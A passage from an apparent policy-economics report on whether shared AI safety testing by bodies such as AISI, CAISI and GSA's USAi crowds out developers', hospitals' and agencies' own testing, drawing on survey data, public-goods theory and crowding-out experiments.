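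Outsiders averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77. Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found the reports. They searched for outside work topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, so a paper on bias was included because it measured bias. A developer's report was included whatever it contained, and scored 0 on every topic it skipped. The outside papers cannot have been scored the same way, because zeros for topics such as carbon emissions would have pulled their average far below 2.64. The figures show that outsiders write in detail about the topics they choose, but not that they cover more topics.

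The trend in developers' own scores is more useful. The table shows yearly averages, calculated from Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages and weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Developers' average score (0 to 3) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
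| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| All seven topics | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Number of models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |

Developers' scores fell most, by 86%, on environmental cost, which outsiders can do little to assess unless the developer tells them how much computing it used and where. The score for data workers' conditions, another topic on which outsiders depend on developers' disclosures, fell by about 82%, though it was only 0.35 to begin with. Bias fell by about 39% and sensitive content by about 28%. If developers were leaving these topics to outsiders, their scores should have fallen most on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, where outsiders do the most thorough work.

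Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and the reasons they gave for the decline had little to do with outside testing. One said that developers downplay bias in the current political climate and often run evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad.

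The timing doesn't fit displacement well either. Across all sources, the level of detail peaked in 2024 and trends then varied by topic, so outside reporting did not rise steadily as developers' reporting declined.

New developers entering the data could explain part of the decline, since the number of models rose from 17 in 2022 to 74 in 2024. But some companies also reported less than before. Meta published detailed bias results for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then mentioned bias only vaguely in its latest release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

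Two limits of this study matter a lot for shared safety testing. A company that stops publishing bias results may still be testing for bias. The researchers also left out joint reports with AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those cover dangers such as biological weapons rather than the seven topics. The study therefore would not have detected any cuts developers made to their own biosecurity testing because of AISI's work.

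### Hospitals and their own patients

Hospitals are in some ways a better place to look for displacement, because there are thousands of them and a national survey asks whether they test AI tools on their own data. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 American hospitals. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

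Some of the remaining hospitals had tested at least a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey but reports partial testing separately. In 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and another 17% had tested a few or some. For bias, the figures were 44% and 29%. Nong's figures probably leave out hospitals with partial testing, since they are so close to the "most or all" figures.

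Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports Nong's finding that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those relying on their electronic health records supplier. Nong's team's explanation is that building a model and testing one take similar skills. This is simpler than explaining the difference by displacement, although a hospital that buys a finished product might well assume that the supplier has already tested it. Hospitals with higher profit margins and members of larger hospital groups also tested more.

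AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists the team's other suggested reasons for weak testing: cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm and a belief that nobody requires it. A hospital could have all of these problems without any central provider. Low local spending alone is therefore weak evidence of free-riding, and withdrawing a free central service from such a hospital might leave it with no testing at all.

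Chang and colleagues also found that customers of the largest health-records supplier were more likely than other hospitals to test locally, even though they presumably had at least as much reason to trust their supplier. This suggests against displacement, but differences in the hospitals' money and size could also explain it.

Local testing then became more thorough, as the 2024 survey shows.

| Hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
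|---|---|---|
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |

Nearly all of the change came from hospitals testing more of their models, while the share of hospitals that tested any stayed almost the same. The survey's response rate fell from 58% to 51% between the two years. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but can't rule out that hospitals with good testing were more likely to reply.

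Neither study compares hospitals that had a shared testing service with hospitals that didn't, and both cover only predictive AI. Many hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which writes clinical notes and messages to patients. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Only 29% of those users had developed any of their tools themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals using predictive AI. If hospitals learn to test AI by building it, many may now be using tools they are poorly equipped to check.

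### Why a central test can't replace a local one

A central laboratory can measure how well a tool works on the laboratory's data, but a hospital needs to know how well it works on its own patients, and the two results can be very different.

Suppose a tool warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It catches a share *s* of the patients who have sepsis and wrongly flags a share *f* of those who don't. If a share *p* of all patients have it, the share of warnings that are correct is

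*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a tool flags 80% of patients with sepsis (*s*) and 10% of patients without it (*f*). At a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of the warnings are correct. At a hospital where 2% have it, only 14% are correct, and staff may start ignoring the tool because they see about six false alarms for every correct warning.

A central tester could correct for this if it knew *p* at each hospital. But *s* and *f* are likely to differ between hospitals too. One hospital enters blood results within the hour and another the next morning, which may be too late for the warning to help. A ward may not fill in a field that the tool relies on. McDill reports Nong's concern that hospitals with few resources buy tools designed for patients who may differ greatly from their own. No central test set can contain every hospital's patients and record-keeping habits,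 and hospitals' own records are private.

The central provider could instead write the test and let each hospital run it on its own records. The hospital would save the cost of writing a test but would still pay to run it and interpret the results. A hospital that had done no testing because it couldn't write a test might then spend money on testing for the first time, which would be crowding in.

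### USAi and the federal agencies

The US government already has a shared service of roughly this kind. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI tools. GSA (2025) says agencies can compare products from different vendors side by side and track performance and use on dashboards. GSA launched the platform as an "evaluation suite" at no cost to agencies.

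MeriTalk (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using USAi and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk but gives the number as 16, which may be a slip for 60, so the target is uncertain.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced that CAISI would support USAi's evaluation work. GSA says the aim is to develop clearer and more consistent ways of testing AI before agencies use it in real-world settings.

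USAi is meant to replace some local spending. Bordoloi describes it as a place where agencies can test AI without building and maintaining separate infrastructure. If 25 agencies cancel plans to build their own secure test environments, the government saves money and probably loses very little. It would lose more if a benefits agency compared two chatbots on USAi, picked the better one and then skipped testing it on the agency's own benefit claims. We can't tell which of these is happening from the number of participating agencies or their access to a dashboard.

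USAi may soon provide better evidence. MeriTalk reports that GSA was preparing to start recovering its costs in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If agencies have to pay, their decisions will show roughly what the service is worth to them. An agency that stays at a price of $50,000 values it at at least that much, and one that leaves values it at less, assuming it had the money. Researchers could use those prices to calculate a displacement rate. The fees will also make budgets harder to interpret, because an agency might pay for USAi by cutting its own testing. Researchers could mistake that cut for free-riding as easily as they could mistake top-slicing for it.

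### Governments that rely on one another's tests

AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. When either institute finds a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, people in every country that uses the model can benefit, so only a few of the governments whose people can benefit pay for the testing. This doesn't show that any government spends less because another spends more, because a government with no testing institute might have had none even if other governments hadn't paid for testing.

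Donors also fund some tests for a public body, the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs philanthropic money, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force testing whether AI models manipulate people. The task force's work for the Office was due in August, when the Office's new enforcement powers were due to take effect. Another grant pays FAR.AI, a research organisation, to develop manipulation tests for a consortium that serves the Office.

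The donors may have paid for something the Office could not have bought in time, or they may have saved European taxpayers $200,000. Founders Pledge naturally presents the grants as filling a gap. It could be right, but checking would require knowing what the Office had planned to spend before the donors arrived.

Governments contribute more than money, as a dispute in 2026 showed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on a Telegraph story of 11 October, says that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release, but has since dropped the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

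The American request discouraged the British from testing American models, whereas a government that only wanted to free-ride would have encouraged them to do so at British expense. Reuters doesn't report the reason for the request, but the administration may have worried about secrecy or wanted its own institute to go first. British taxpayers were therefore paying for a service whose value depended partly on a decision in Washington. If access had stayed closed, AISI's budget could have remained the same while its tests became less useful to everyone, and a displacement rate based on that budget would have overstated what the centre was providing.

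### A study that could measure displacement

A good study would collect testing budgets for several years before and after some organisations gained access to a central service, and compare them with the budgets of similar organisations that had no access.

Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the average own spending of the organisations with access, before and after they got it, and let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the same averages for the others. If the service is worth *V* to each user, the displacement rate is

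[(*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*T*₂ − *T*₁)] / *V*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at $400,000 a year. Spending rises to $420,000 in the group with access to the service and to $480,000 in the group without it, a difference of $60,000. If the service is worth $150,000, the displacement rate is $60,000 divided by $150,000, or 40%. A researcher who looked only at the organisations with access would see a $20,000 rise and conclude that the service had crowded in spending.

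This comparison works only if the two groups' testing budgets would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is unlikely if organisations could choose when to join. The first agencies to sign up for USAi may be those most excited about AI, whose testing budgets were about to grow anyway, and that growth would hide some of the displacement. The best solution is to assign the joining order by lottery. GSA can't connect every agency on the same day, so a lottery need not delay the overall rollout.

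An agency that expects free testing next year may put off buying any this year. This would lower spending in the comparison group and again make displacement look too small. The researchers could check for this by not telling some agencies their joining dates until shortly beforehand, though budget officers might object.

The design also requires a service that outsiders can't use. If a central provider publishes its results online, the comparison group gets them too. The design therefore suits a secure test platform or a team of visiting experts much better than a free download.

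Sample size is a bigger obstacle to studying federal agencies. Testing budgets probably vary a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to the service. If the change in an organisation's budget has a standard deviation of $200,000, a study would need about 175 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a $60,000 difference. USAi would have fewer than 100 agencies in total even if GSA added all 60.

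More than 2,000 hospitals answer the national survey, which is enough for the lottery. As *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes, the survey already includes a suitable question about what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI has been tested on local data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after installation. It would also need to ask about staff hours, contractors and computing for testing, with any fee for the central service listed separately. Hospitals in the same group often share a budget and a technical team, so the lottery should assign whole groups, which would raise the number of hospitals needed.

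Researchers should pair the spending figures with the inventory of tests and the planted faults proposed earlier, so they can tell whether a hospital dropped duplicate work or its only check of how the AI system performs on local patients.

Researchers cannot reach 175 developers in each group, so they would have to follow a few companies closely. *Evaluation Cards*, a project to make AI test results easier to interpret, has a monitoring tool covering 101,843 results for 5,816 models. The tool could show when a company stopped publishing a kind of test that an outside body had started to run. The American request over British testing could also serve as a small experiment. If developers ran more biosecurity or hacking tests of their own while AISI had no early access, and fewer once access returned, that would suggest that AISI's testing displaces theirs. But companies may not publish every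 test they run, so researchers would still need developers to show them, in confidence, what they spent.

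## Theory: when shared provision leads others to spend less

In the standard economic model of this problem, several people each decide how much to pay towards something that benefits all of them, and nobody can make the others pay. If a government taxes these people and spends the money on the same thing, the model predicts that they will cut their own payments by exactly the amount of the tax. Total spending stays the same, so the displacement rate is 100%.

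Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* that moving money between contributors leaves their total contribution unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to a tax. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) worked out in *On the private provision of public goods* what happens when the sums are large enough to change who contributes.

### Two hospital groups

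Suppose two hospital groups each have a budget of 90, in thousands of pounds. Each spends some of it on testing AI tools that both use, and publishes the results, so the testing protects both groups equally. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be what they spend on testing, *G* the total, and *x* what a group has left for everything else. Each group values its position at

ln *x* + ln *G*

The logarithms mean that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. Group 1 takes the other group's spending as given and chooses *g*₁ to maximise ln(90 − *g*₁) + ln(*g*₁ + *g*₂). Another pound of testing costs it 1/(90 − *g*₁) in other things and gains it 1/(*g*₁ + *g*₂), so it stops when the two are equal:

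*g*₁ = 45 − *g*₂/2

For every extra pound that group 2 spends, group 1 cuts its own spending on testing by 50p. Group 2 responds to group 1 in the same way. Both groups can follow this rule at once only when each spends 30, for a total of 60.

Both groups would prefer a higher total. A pound of testing helps both groups, but the group that pays for it counts only its own benefit. If they could make a binding agreement, they would each spend 45, for a total of 90.

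Now suppose the government taxes each group 10 and spends the 20 on the same kind of testing. Each group has 80 left and still wants its other spending to equal total spending on testing, so 80 − *g* = 2*g* + 20. Each group spends 20 on testing, and the total is still 60. If the government's 20 comes from outside the groups instead, the condition is 90 − *g* = 2*g* + 20. Each group then spends 23.3 on testing, and the total rises to 66.7.

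| Policy | Each group's own testing | Central testing | Total testing | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 60 | n/a |
| Tax each group 10 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100% |
| 20 of outside money | 23.3 | 20 | 66.7 | 67% |
| Tax each group 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 75% |
| Tax each group 45 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 67% |

The tax of 10 comes out of the group's whole budget, unlike top-slicing from a testing budget, so the group could keep spending 30 on testing by spending 10 less on other things. It doesn't, because the centre has already bought tests that the group would otherwise have bought.

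In Warr's proof, the offset is exact because what a contributor spends on everything else depends only on prices and on the total amount of the public good (here, total testing). Adding up all the contributors' budgets gives one equation in their combined money and the total, so the total doesn't depend on who holds the money. If the government moved 10 from one hospital group to the other, the richer group would spend 40 on testing, the poorer one would spend 20, and the total would still be 60. This holds even if the contributors have different tastes.

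### Where the result breaks down

A group can offset a tax only up to the amount it was already spending, which is 30 in the example. At a tax of 40, both groups have stopped paying voluntarily, and the government decides the total. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, argue that this limit matters a great deal in practice. Voluntary payments in a large economy fall far short of the ideal amount, so a government that tried to get close to it would have to tax some people more than they had been giving.

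Complete displacement also requires that the tax fall on people who contribute. A third hospital group with a budget of 50 would spend nothing on testing, because the other two already provide more than it would choose to buy. If the government taxes this group 10 and spends the money on central testing, the group has no testing of its own to cut. The other two cut theirs to 26.7 each, and the total rises to 63.3. Few of the British taxpayers who fund AISI would otherwise have paid for AI testing, so its budget is closer to outside money than to a tax on contributors, and the prediction of complete displacement doesn't apply to it.

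The model does still predict a lot of displacement, though the two-thirds in the table depends on the formula. If *n* equal groups value their position at ln *x* + *a* ln *G*, and all of them still pay something, the displacement rate for outside money is

*n* / (*n* + *a*)

With ten groups that care as much about testing as about everything else (*a* = 1), the offset is 91%. With two groups that care a tenth as much about testing (*a* = 0.1), it is 95%. Real organisations spend a small part of their budgets on testing AI, so the lower value of *a* is more realistic. Unlike these percentages, the exact offset of a small tax on contributors doesn't depend on the logarithms.

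Warr's proof covers a single public good, but safety testing includes several. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), describes how the result can still hold if some contributors fund more than one good. Suppose one institute pays for biosecurity tests, a second pays for biosecurity and language tests, and a third pays for language tests only. If money moves from the first institute to the third, the first cuts its biosecurity work, the third expands its language work, and the second moves money from language to biosecurity. Total spending on each type of test is unchanged. But this requires the second institute to replace linguists with biologists at no cost, which seems unlikely over a year or two.

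Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, find that when there are several public goods, voluntary payment typically produces the wrong mix as well as too little. A central provider could therefore help by paying for the tests that everyone else neglects, even if it didn't increase total spending.

Other changes to the model also weaken the prediction that government money displaces private money pound for pound. In *Differentiated Public Goods*, Chung (2024) allows people to prefer different public goods and finds that displacement is no longer one for one. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know one another's incomes, displacement can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

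### A lump sum or a match

How the centre pays out its money can matter more than where the money came from. Suppose an outside funder has 60 to spend on the two original hospital groups. If it spends the 60 directly on tests, each group cuts its own testing from 30 to 10, and total testing rises from 60 to 80.

The funder could instead match every pound the groups spend, so that each pound from a group buys two pounds of testing. With logarithmic utility, each group still does best by spending 30, because doubling *G* adds the same constant, ln 2, to its utility whatever it spends. The funder pays 60, total testing is 120, and displacement is zero.

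The match's zero effect on local spending depends on the logarithms. If each group instead values its position at −1/*x* − 1/*G*, it cares more about balance between *x* and *G*, and it cuts its own testing to 23.5 under the match. The funder pays 47 and the total is 94, compared with about 76 if the funder gave the same 47 as a lump sum. If the value is √*x* + √*G*, each group raises its testing to 45, so the match crowds in local spending. In all these cases the match gives a higher total than a lump sum of the same size, but whether local budgets rise or fall depends on how readily the groups will give up other things for cheaper testing.

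Andreoni and Bergstrom prove more generally that raising the rate of a tax-funded subsidy always increases the total, as long as people want more of both the public good and other things when they are richer. In the hospital example, suppose the government pays half the cost of all testing and taxes the two groups equally to cover it. Each group knows that a pound of its own testing will cost it 75p, made up of 50p paid directly and 25p in extra tax, because the other group pays the remaining 25p. Total testing rises from 60 to 72, and the government collects 36 in tax to fund the subsidy. If it had spent that 36 directly on tests, the total would have stayed at 60.

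The subsidy can fail to raise total spending, depending on how the government funds it. In a second version of the model, which Andreoni and Bergstrom take from Andreoni's earlier work, the government fixes the taxes first, pays the subsidies out of them and spends whatever is left on the public good. If it taxes each group 10 and refunds 20% of what the group spends, each group spends 25 and gets 5 back. The government has 10 left to spend, and the total is 60 again.

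The subsidy has no effect here because it doesn't make testing cheaper. When a group spends another pound, it gets 20p back, but the government has 20p less to spend on testing, so the group pays 80p for 80p of extra testing. A testing institute would create the same problem if it paid matching grants out of the fixed budget it uses to write tests. To avoid this, it would need to fund the grants separately, so that hospitals' claims don't reduce the money it has for writing tests.

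Andreoni and Bergstrom also consider what happens if contributors can promise to adjust their payments to one another's. The subsidy can then lose its effect, although other outcomes are possible. They think a government could usually prevent this with rules that make everyone decide at once, but they accept some doubt about whether this would work when decisions are repeated. Simultaneous decisions are also harder to arrange among a few national institutes whose staff meet regularly and see one another's budgets every year.

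### When an organisation values its own contribution

In the model so far, a hospital group doesn't care whether it or someone else pays for a test. James Andreoni thought this assumption was wrong for charity. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he supposes that people also give because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given. A government grant doesn't satisfy these motives for donors, so it displaces only part of their own giving.

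Organisations also have practical reasons to prefer their own testing. A developer that tests its own models trains its staff, can answer a regulator's questions and may learn how to fix the product. The economic model treats these benefits like a warm glow, because the developer gets them only from its own work.

If each hospital group also gains half of ln *g* in value from its own spending on testing, *g*, each group spends 45 when there is no central money. An outside grant of 20 then lowers their combined spending by 4.5, so displacement is 22%, compared with 67% without the added term. If the 20 comes from taxing the two groups instead, displacement is 72%, mostly because the tax leaves them poorer.

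A warm glow matters much more when there are many contributors. With 100 groups and no warm glow, the formula implies that the groups cut their own spending by 99% of the amount of outside money. With the warm glow just described, the figure is about 1%.

In *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, Ribar and Wilhelm (2002) describe two opposing effects of adding contributors. Each new contributor offsets part of any central payment, which increases displacement. But more contributors also provide more of the public good, so each cares less about adding to it and gives mainly for the sake of giving, which reduces displacement. They show that as the number of contributors grows without limit, displacement approaches either zero or 100%, except in a narrow set of cases. For many common formulas, it approaches zero. This could help explain why laboratory experiments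 with small groups have found more displacement than studies of real donations with many donors.

Under reasonable assumptions, therefore, theory can predict that a free service with thousands of users will displace almost all of their own spending on testing, or almost none of it. The result depends on whether users get anything from their own testing that the service can't give them. A hospital that tests only because the rules require some test may get nothing more from doing its own, but a developer's security team probably learns a great deal from doing the work itself.

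### The best test and the weakest member

So far, we have assumed that a pound of testing counts the same whoever spends it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that everyone's safety sometimes depends instead on the best single effort, and sometimes on the worst.

Suppose several teams look for a dangerous flaw in the same widely used model. Once the most skilled team finds it and the developer fixes it, all users are safer, and the other teams' work has added little. In this case, it can be efficient for one institute to do all the testing. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so more testing of careful developers' models won't stop them if a careless developer's model is available.

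Hal Varian, one of the three economists behind the 1986 paper, applied this distinction to computer systems. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each participant chooses an effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit and receives a value *v* if the system works. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*

where *P* is the probability that the system works. *F* is the sum of the efforts, the largest effort or the smallest, depending on the system.

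Suppose *P* is 1 − *e*^(−*F*) and each unit of effort costs either of two hospitals 1. A working system is worth 10 to hospital A and 5 to hospital B. If their efforts add up, A keeps working until total effort is 2.3 and the system is 90% reliable. B would have stopped at 1.6, or 80%, so it does nothing, and A supplies all the effort because it has more to gain relative to its costs.

If a central provider adds one unit of effort, A cuts its own by one unit, so displacement is complete even though the money came from outside. In the logarithmic model, a hospital group uses some of the money it saves to buy more testing. In Varian's model, being richer doesn't make a hospital want more reliability, so it keeps all of the saving.

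The order of decisions matters too. If A can commit first to doing nothing, B will do the work, but only to its own lower standard of 80% reliability. A then gets a benefit worth 8 without spending anything, compared with 6.7 if it pays for 90% reliability itself. Varian concludes that the participant with less to gain should commit first. Among governments, this would mean getting the less interested ones to announce their testing budgets before the most interested ones.

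Now suppose the two hospitals share patient records through a network that an intruder can enter at either one, so reliability depends on the smaller effort. A gains nothing by doing more than B. Both stop at an effort of 1.6, which makes the system 80% reliable. It would be 87% reliable if they chose what was best for them jointly. They could also settle at a lower level if each expected the other to do little. Central testing has no effect if it leaves B's effort unchanged.

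Helping B do its own work is much more effective. If the centre pays half of B's costs, B raises its effort to 2.3. A then matches B's effort without receiving any money, because A's effort is no longer wasted. Reliability rises to 90%. B's own spending falls from 1.6 to about 1.2, but A's rises by more, so the hospitals together spend slightly more than before.

Adding members makes this kind of system worse, because the more hospitals join the network, the more likely it is that one finds testing very expensive and limits all the others. Where efforts add up, new members can only help, since one of them may be able to test more cheaply than anyone already there.

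Varian also finds that the two cases need different legal rules. Where efforts add up, the law can place liability for failures on the participant that can prevent them most cheaply. Where the outcome depends on the smallest effort, making participants pay for every failure doesn't generally lead everybody to make the right effort. A standard of care works better, and participants then pay only if they fell below it. Requiring every hospital to carry out certain local checks would set such a standard. A maintenance-of-effort rule based on past spending would be weaker, because the hospital that had spent least would have the lowest target.

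### Why cheaper tools can raise local spending

Central and local testing are substitutes when more of one makes the other less worthwhile. For example, a published score for a model gives others less reason to run the same test again. Central and local testing are complements when more of one makes the other more worthwhile, as when the centre supplies software that a hospital uses to test a sepsis tool on its own patients.

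Suppose a hospital uses ten AI tools. Checking the most important one on local patients is worth £10,000 to the hospital, checking the next is worth £9,000, and so on down to £1,000. The hospital checks every tool for which checking is worth more than it costs.

| Cost of one local check | Tools checked | Hospital's own spending |
|---|---|---|
| £8,500, with no shared software | 2 | £17,000 |
| £4,500, with a basic shared harness | 6 | £27,000 |
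| £1,500, with a largely automatic harness | 9 | £13,500 |

The basic harness raises local spending by £10,000 because the hospital now finds it worth checking four more tools. The better harness lowers local spending below its original level, which on its own would suggest displacement, but the hospital checks more than four times as many tools as it did with no help.

How cheaper testing tools affect a hospital's spending depends on how many useful checks were too expensive before. A hospital that already tests everything it cares about will only save money, but if high costs had stopped it from testing at all, any spending is new. Many American hospitals use generative AI but have built none of it themselves. For them, shared testing software seems more likely to start local spending than to replace it, provided that someone at the hospital has time to run the checks.

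The same central service can be both a substitute for local testing and a complement to it. A hospital in Nairobi has a stronger reason to check its own records if an institute reports that a note-taking tool makes more errors in Kiswahili, but may not check them if the institute reports only that the tool passed. A central provider that wants to encourage local testing could publish the weaknesses it found and list what it didn't test, instead of reporting only a pass.

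### Why the largest member may pay most

Countries that share the benefits of AI testing are in a similar position to military allies. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out the classic argument in *An economic theory of alliances* (1966), using NATO as their example. The largest ally has the most to protect, so it keeps buying defence after the smaller allies have all the protection they are willing to pay for. The smaller allies can then rely on the largest one, whose share of the alliance's defence costs ends up greater than its share of the alliance's wealth.

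If the two hospital groups have budgets of 110 and 70, total testing is still 60, but the larger group pays 50 of it and the smaller pays 10. The larger group has 57% more money and pays five times as much. With budgets of 120 and 60, the smaller group pays nothing. The pattern becomes more extreme in large alliances. Faias and colleagues cite Andreoni's result that when there are many potential contributors, only the richest one pays.

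The larger group also ends up no better off than the smaller one. With budgets of 110 and 70, each group has 60 left for everything else and benefits from the same 60 of testing. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) trace this "exploitation of the rich by the poor" to Warr's result.

An obvious remedy is for each group to pay according to what it gains. Under the logarithmic formula, each group then spends half its budget on testing, so the larger pays 55 and the smaller pays 35, for a total of 90. But this leaves the smaller group worse off. It has only 35 left for other things, and the extra testing is worth less to it than what it gives up, so it would refuse to sign. If the combined budget stayed at 180, the smaller group would gain only if its own budget were above 80 and the larger group's were below 100.

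Buchholz and colleagues find that everyone gains from such an agreement if incomes aren't too unequal or if there are many countries. The number of countries matters because voluntary payment works so badly in large groups. Ten hospital groups with 90 each would provide about 82 of testing in total if they acted separately, and 450 if each paid in half of its 90. An international fund for AI testing may therefore be easier to justify to small countries if many countries join at once.

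The main objection to Olson and Zeckhauser is that defence is only partly a shared good. An army also guards its own country's coast, deals with disasters at home and supports local industry. The economist Todd Sandler and others have argued that allies pay a fairer share when more of the benefits are private, since no ally can get private benefits from another's spending. The warm-glow formula can also represent these benefits. With half of ln *g* added to each group's value, the groups with budgets of 110 and 70 spend about 59 and 32. The larger group then spends 1.8 times as much as the smaller, compared with five times without the added term.

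AI testing has private benefits for governments too. A national institute gives ministers their own advisers, trains local experts and can test in the country's own languages. If these benefits matter more than the shared findings, smaller countries should be willing to pay for their own institutes even when a larger country has one.

Government budgets don't fit Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction well. The United States has a much larger economy than Britain, yet CAISI's budget is far smaller than AISI's. Private benefits could explain part of this, if British ministers get advice or influence from AISI that they couldn't get from an American institute. The comparison also leaves out what American developers spend on testing their own models. If that spending were included, the United States might well be paying the most.

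## Laboratory experiments: do people give less when others provide?

Theory allows for almost any amount of displacement, depending on how much people value making their own contribution. Experiments can narrow the range because researchers control how much money everyone has and can change how much somebody else provides without changing anything else.

### The public-goods game

Suppose four people each get $10. Each decides privately how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among all four, regardless of how much each put in.

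If nobody contributes, everybody leaves with $10. If everybody contributes everything, the fund grows from $40 to $80 and everybody leaves with $20. If one person keeps her $10 while the others contribute theirs, she leaves with $25 and they leave with $15. Each dollar she contributes returns only 50 cents to her, so she earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But that dollar returns $2 to the group as a whole, so the group earns the most when everybody contributes everything.

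In public goods games, people typically contribute about half of their money in the first round and less as the game goes on. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* offers two explanations for the decline among adults. Some may learn that they earn more by free-riding, or they may be confused at first and come to understand the rules. If companies behave similarly, their initial contributions to a voluntary pool like the AI Safety Fund are a poor guide to what they will pay later.

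This version of the game can't properly test displacement, because a selfish player already contributes nothing and has nothing to cut when someone else provides more.

### Taxing the players

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, changed the payoffs so that even selfish players would contribute something. He put students in groups of three and gave each student seven tokens per round. If all three tried to maximize their own earnings, each would contribute three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three contributed six, each would earn $1.09, but a player who contributed nothing while the other two contributed six each would earn $2.10.

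Other students played the same game after a compulsory contribution of two tokens each, which worked like a tax. Selfish players would cut their voluntary contributions from three tokens to one, fully offsetting the compulsory two. Each version had 36 players and ran for 20 rounds, with new groups every four rounds.

Students contributed an average of 2.78 tokens without the tax. When taxed two tokens, they voluntarily contributed an average of 1.35 more on top of the tax. Voluntary contributions thus fell by 1.43 tokens, a displacement rate of 71.5%. The rate was 84% in the last round before each change of groups, when students could no longer encourage the same partners to give by being generous themselves.

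Players might have picked numbers near the middle of the range they were shown, which would make displacement look smaller than it was. Andreoni checked this by showing 18 other students the original range and telling them to contribute at least two tokens. Their average total was 3.35 tokens, the same as under the tax.

His results also suggest that learning alone does not explain the usual decline in contributions. Average contributions rose every time the players changed groups, with or without the tax. Players who gave less only because they had learned that it earned them more would have had no reason to give more after changing groups.

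Andreoni suggests that the tax made generosity safer, because each player knew that the other two would contribute at least two tokens. National testing institutes might react similarly if each government promised a minimum budget. A government that worries about paying for everyone else would then have less to fear from spending above the minimum.

Other researchers have found more displacement with similar designs. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's experiment and found almost complete displacement. Chan, Godby and colleagues (2002), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two sizes of tax and changed the groups every round. Of their three comparisons, they could rule out complete displacement only in the one closest to Andreoni's design.

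### One giver and one recipient

How much a player gives in these games depends partly on what she expects from the others. Bolton and Katok (1998) point out in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* that this makes Andreoni's result hard to interpret. Players who care about one another's earnings could settle on three tokens each without the tax and five with it, even if none of them gets satisfaction from the act of giving.

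Bolton and Katok used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. In one version, 42 givers started with $18 and their recipients with $2. In the other, 73 givers started with $15 and their recipients with $5, as if the government had moved $3 between them. Many givers either gave nothing or made the final split equal. An equal split takes a gift of $8 in the $18 version and $5 in the $15 version, so givers who split equally offset the $3 completely. Others offset less of it, and overall, lower giving offset 73.7% of the $3.

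The evidence that displacement was incomplete is fairly weak, since a result this far from complete would occur by chance about one time in 22 if displacement were actually complete. The wording also made a large difference. Students gave much more when Bolton and Katok described a "distribution task" than in their earlier experiment, which described a game between Player A and Player B.

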